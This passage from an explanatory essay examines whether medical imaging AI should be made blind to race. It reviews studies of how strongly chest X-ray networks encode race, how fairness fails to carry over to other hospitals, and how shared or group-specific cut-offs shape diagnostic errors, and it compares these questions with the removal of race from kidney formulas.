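The best reply to them builds on those concessions. Their proofs are about perfect blindness, but in practice developers only reduce how strongly a network encodes race. A network may also rely on race because it predicts disease at the hospital where the network was trained. That link may differ at other hospitals, so a developer might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy at the first hospital in exchange for more reliable results elsewhere. Whether that trade is worthwhile is an empirical question.

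### Encoding and fairness at a new hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* supports the reply. The study trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. Each combination was run with 12 settings, three times per setting. The study used probes to measure how strongly each network encoded the attribute, then compared how often the network called ill patients healthy in two large groups, such as Black and white patients.

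Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. For race and effusion, the correlation was 0.71, so differences in encoding account for about half of the variation in the gap. For the other four combinations that the researchers highlight, it ranged from 0.59, for sex and a collapsed lung, to 0.82, for age and "no finding". The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between age groups. The correlations do not prove that encoding causes the gaps, because networks trained with different settings differ in other ways too. But the result fits Brown and colleagues' finding that increasing race encoding made errors more unequal.

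Some of the training methods aimed directly at blindness through adversarial training, which, like the negative multipliers in Brown and colleagues' experiment, makes the shared layers discard information about race or another characteristic. The researchers tested one form meant to make the layers' output independent of the characteristic across all patients, and another meant to do so among patients with the same diagnosis. Other methods gave small groups more weight. Several of these methods worked well at the home hospital. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks' rates of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Adversarial training and one of the weighting methods could close this gap with little loss of AUC.

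For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between racial groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.64), as expected from the conflict between equal error rates and calibration.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. A network's AUC in Boston predicted its AUC elsewhere well, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was positive but weak.

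A correction can fail elsewhere because it balances the errors for one hospital's patients, and a new hospital changes the errors of each group by a different amount:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + (change for one group − change for the other)

In one of the study's examples, a network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of about 3 points. No adjustment at Stanford could have prevented this unless the developers had known how Boston would differ.

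The finding most relevant to making models blind to race is about choosing a network without data from the hospital that will use it. The researchers compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. On average, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps between groups on the outside data than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best.

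This is good evidence for reducing encoding in general but weak evidence in the case of race. Stanford's is the only outside collection with race labels, so only 8 of the 42 combinations involve race, all from one hospital. The reported p-values are as small as 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they come from comparing sets of 1,000 resamples, and drawing more resamples would shrink them further. They do not measure how much the result would change at other hospitals.

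Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, said in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and, where they have enough data, train models on those patients. The US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test a model at an outside hospital.

### Models trained on reports instead of labels

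Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels, so they might be expected to avoid some of the labellers' biases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, which learned from the Boston collection. CheXzero diagnoses pneumonia by checking whether an X-ray matches "The patient has pneumonia" better than "The patient has no pneumonia".

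On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero roughly matched or outperformed three radiologists, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions. But its rate of missed illness varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' did, including between Black and white patients. The comparison by race rests on few people. If the 666 images have the same racial mix as the rest of the Stanford collection, only about 36 show Black patients, and fewer show Black patients with any given condition.

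The model also encoded race, though no one had trained it to. On 480 Boston images balanced by age, sex and race, a probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did little better than guessing. In Glocker and colleagues' Stanford experiment, the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs also gave an AUC of 0.78. CheXzero started from a model trained on general images and captions, so it may have learned little about race from the reports.

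Yang and colleagues also tried adding the patient's race, sex or age to the sentence, as in "The Black patient has no lung opacity". The gaps shrank for some conditions but not for pneumonia. Compared with an ordinary network trained on disease labels, CheXzero had smaller gaps in Boston and generally larger ones elsewhere. This matches the finding that a model that is fair where it was trained may not be fair in other places.

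### Training for invariance

In *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025) trained networks to ignore race, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. Each training step picks a diagnosis, then draws X-rays with that diagnosis from different groups, such as Black and white patients. One loss term pulls the features of these X-rays together, and another spreads features out so that the network can't satisfy the first by giving every image the same features. Because the X-rays being compared share a diagnosis, the method aims for the looser version of blindness.

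The table shows diagnostic AUCs at a hospital that supplied no training images, averaged over three network designs.

| Diagnosis, and where the network trained and was tested | Ordinary training | Ignoring race | Ignoring sex | Ignoring beam direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, Stanford then Boston | 0.909 | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| Effusion, Boston then Stanford | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.938 |
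| Enlarged heart, Stanford then Boston | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Enlarged heart, Boston then Stanford | 0.856 | 0.898 | 0.911 | 0.902 |

The networks trained to ignore race transferred better in three of the four cases and about equally well in the other. This counts against the view that reducing racial information must make diagnosis worse. However, the networks trained to ignore sex or beam direction improved by about as much, so the gain may come from something all three versions share, such as the extra terms steadying the training, rather than from the loss of racial information. Rasal and colleagues report no error rates by racial group, so their results do not show whether the networks became fairer.

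### One cut-off for every group

Making a network blind to race changes its features, but much of the inequality in errors may arise later, when the hospital turns scores into decisions. Suppose that white patients' scores for effusion follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 1.5 for ill ones, and that each Black patient's score is 0.4 lower than a comparable white patient's. The network ranks ill patients above healthy ones equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.86. But a cut-off that flags 80 per cent of ill white patients and 26 per cent of healthy ones flags only 67 per cent of ill Black patients and 14 per cent of healthy ones.

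*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* finds roughly this pattern in 702,206 images from ten public collections of chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. The researchers built 133 diagnostic models by adding a simple final layer to the frozen features of 13 public networks. Each model had a single cut-off, set to catch 80 per cent of ill patients in a validation set. They measured the difference between the racial groups with the best and worst results. Because this difference is never negative, they compared it with what chance alone would produce.

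| 117 chest X-ray models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in false alarms | 107 | 54 |
| Typical difference in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Difference expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

The racial group with the fewest false alarms was often also the group whose illnesses the models missed most. In Boston, the same group had the lowest rate of false alarms and the lowest rate of detection in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two rates were unrelated. Among Boston patients under 40, a typical model detected the finding in 50 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients who had it and in 70 of 100 from white patients who had it. Among patients without the finding, it wrongly flagged 13 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100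 from white patients.

Changing the training data made little difference. The typical gap in false alarms within a hospital was 9.6 points when the researchers trained networks on equal numbers of images from each racial category, 8.9 with the natural mix, and 9.3 for a network with random weights. Deleting race, sex and age from the reports that some networks learned from did not help either. Because the gap was similar with random weights, it seems to come more from the images, the labels or the final layer than from anything the networks learned about race.

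The study does not show that the networks rank patients equally well in every racial group. In Boston, the typical difference in AUC was 0.06, but in a typical model a difference had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for the number of tests. Differences in the share of illnesses detected were not significant within either hospital, perhaps because there are fewer ill patients. The researchers also did not test whether changing the cut-offs removes the gap.

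Pooling data from different hospitals can create a difference in AUC between races that neither hospital has on its own. In the combined data, the AUC differed significantly by race for 40 of the 117 models. Most of the Black patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals.

A separate cut-off for each racial group would be easy to apply because the network wouldn't need retraining. But staff or software would have to know each patient's race, so the system would not be blind to it. If the scores are calibrated, the network would also flag one patient and not another with the same risk because of race. This is easier to justify if Black patients' scores are too low because radiologists missed some of their illnesses when labelling the training images than if the scores are lower because the illness is rarer among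 them. The study doesn't show which is the case. The researchers cite a less divisive option, in which separate cut-offs for each beam direction, which staff already record, narrowed an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups.

### What removing the signal would cost

The cost of blindness depends on where the racial signal comes from, which the evidence so far leaves open.

If the racial signal came from equipment, such as a brightness window that differs between wards, removing it would lose no information about the patient. Beam direction is a partial exception, because it also reflects how ill the patient is. Removing the signal would also protect the network from failing at a hospital with other settings. Hospitals could achieve the same by processing all images alike, without using race labels.

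If the signal were a trace of illness, removing it could do serious harm. Suppose that untreated high blood pressure has enlarged the hearts of 30 in every 100 Black patients and 15 in every 100 white patients. An enlarged heart is then both a cue to race and the condition the network should detect. A strictly blind network would have to flag both groups equally often, so it would miss ill Black patients or flag healthy white ones. It would also hide a difference caused by unequal treatment from the people who might correct it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a heart ultrasound study by Duffy and colleagues, gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that the signal reflects illness.

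If the signal were inherited, the harm from removing it would depend on the trait. Pigment at the back of the eye changes the background against which disease appears, so a network that could not register pigment might read dark retinas badly. The shape of a collarbone has no bearing on fluid in the chest, so removing that information would lose nothing of medical value. It would also stop the network from using the shape to estimate how common fluid is among people of that race, a rate that can vary between hospitals.

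A racial cue matters for diagnosis if it is a sign of the disease or changes how the disease looks, whether its origin is biological or social. Removing the traces that poor treatment leaves in the body can therefore do the most harm, while some inherited traits can be removed without loss. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* similarly suggests that a model should rely on a patient attribute only as much as the attribute causes the disease, and notes that race may act indirectly, through social and economic conditions that vary with place and time.

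Kim and colleagues' erasure experiment suggests that making models blind to race would reduce average performance in Boston only slightly, but it removed only part of the racial information. Strict blindness would reduce performance more wherever disease rates differ by race.

### Using race prediction to check care

Being able to predict race can also be useful. James Zou, Judy Gichoya, Daniel Ho and Ziad Obermeyer discussed its harms and uses in a 2023 article in *Science*, summarised in Stanford's *James Zou discusses implications of the ability of AI* (2023). American regulators had by then authorised more than 500 medical AI devices. Zou told Stanford HAI that the main danger was a diagnosis that depends on race, or a proxy for it, without the doctor knowing. Stanford HAI's earlier policy brief, *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021), explains that radiologists often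 do not have the patient's race in front of them, so they could not see that a program was failing one group. The brief also warns that altering images might do little to remove the signal of race.

The main use Zou proposes is in hospitals or studies that did not record race, where researchers could predict it from the scans and check whether groups receive similar care. Errors in the predictions would distort such a check. Suppose that a fifth of patients are Black, that staff miss illness in 30 per cent of ill Black patients and 20 per cent of other ill patients, and that the classifier labels about 90 per cent of each group correctly. The missed-illness rate would be about 27 per cent among patients labelled Black and about 20 per cent among the rest, so the measured gap would be about 7 points instead of 10.

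The distortion would be worse if the classifier relied on signs of illness to predict race. It would then label the sickest patients Black more often, whatever their race, and an audit might mistake a difference between sicker and healthier patients for a difference between races. Anyone using race prediction to audit care therefore needs to know which features the classifier relies on, and should first test it on patients whose race the hospital recorded.

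### Race in clinical formulas

Doctors have faced a related choice about whether to use formulas that explicitly include race. KFF's health-policy brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools.

The best-known example is a formula that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. According to Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, the old version raised the result for Black patients by about 16 to 21 per cent, which could hide severe disease and delay a transplant. American patients can usually start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have scored about 21 and had to wait. Hospitals phased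 the old version out in 2022, and the national transplant network ordered programmes to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the formula had held back. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in decisions about medicines too.

Other formulas have changed more slowly. The trade magazine For The Record reports on a study that identified 48 clinical calculators that used race, of which only seven had dropped it. A new formula also does not necessarily change care. Marika Cusick, lead author of the study described in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, pointed out that doctors do not base decisions on the kidney estimate alone.

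The kidney formula's designers could delete its multiplier for race, after which two patients with the same blood test, age and sex got the same result. This does not settle what to do about scans, because a diagnostic network has no such multiplier. Its designers never gave it the patient's race, and any racial information it contains is mixed with information about hearts, lungs and exposure. Separate cut-offs by race would put an explicit racial adjustment back into medicine while doctors are removing others. But unlike the kidney multiplier, which made Black patients look healthier, a lower cut-off for them would catch more of their illnesses.

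*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic et al., 2025) explains that since May 2025, US federal rules have required clinicians and health systems to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination caused by tools that support decisions about patients. A network that reads X-rays appears to be such a tool. A hospital can comply without its network encoding race, but it would struggle to find unequal errors without a record of its patients' race.
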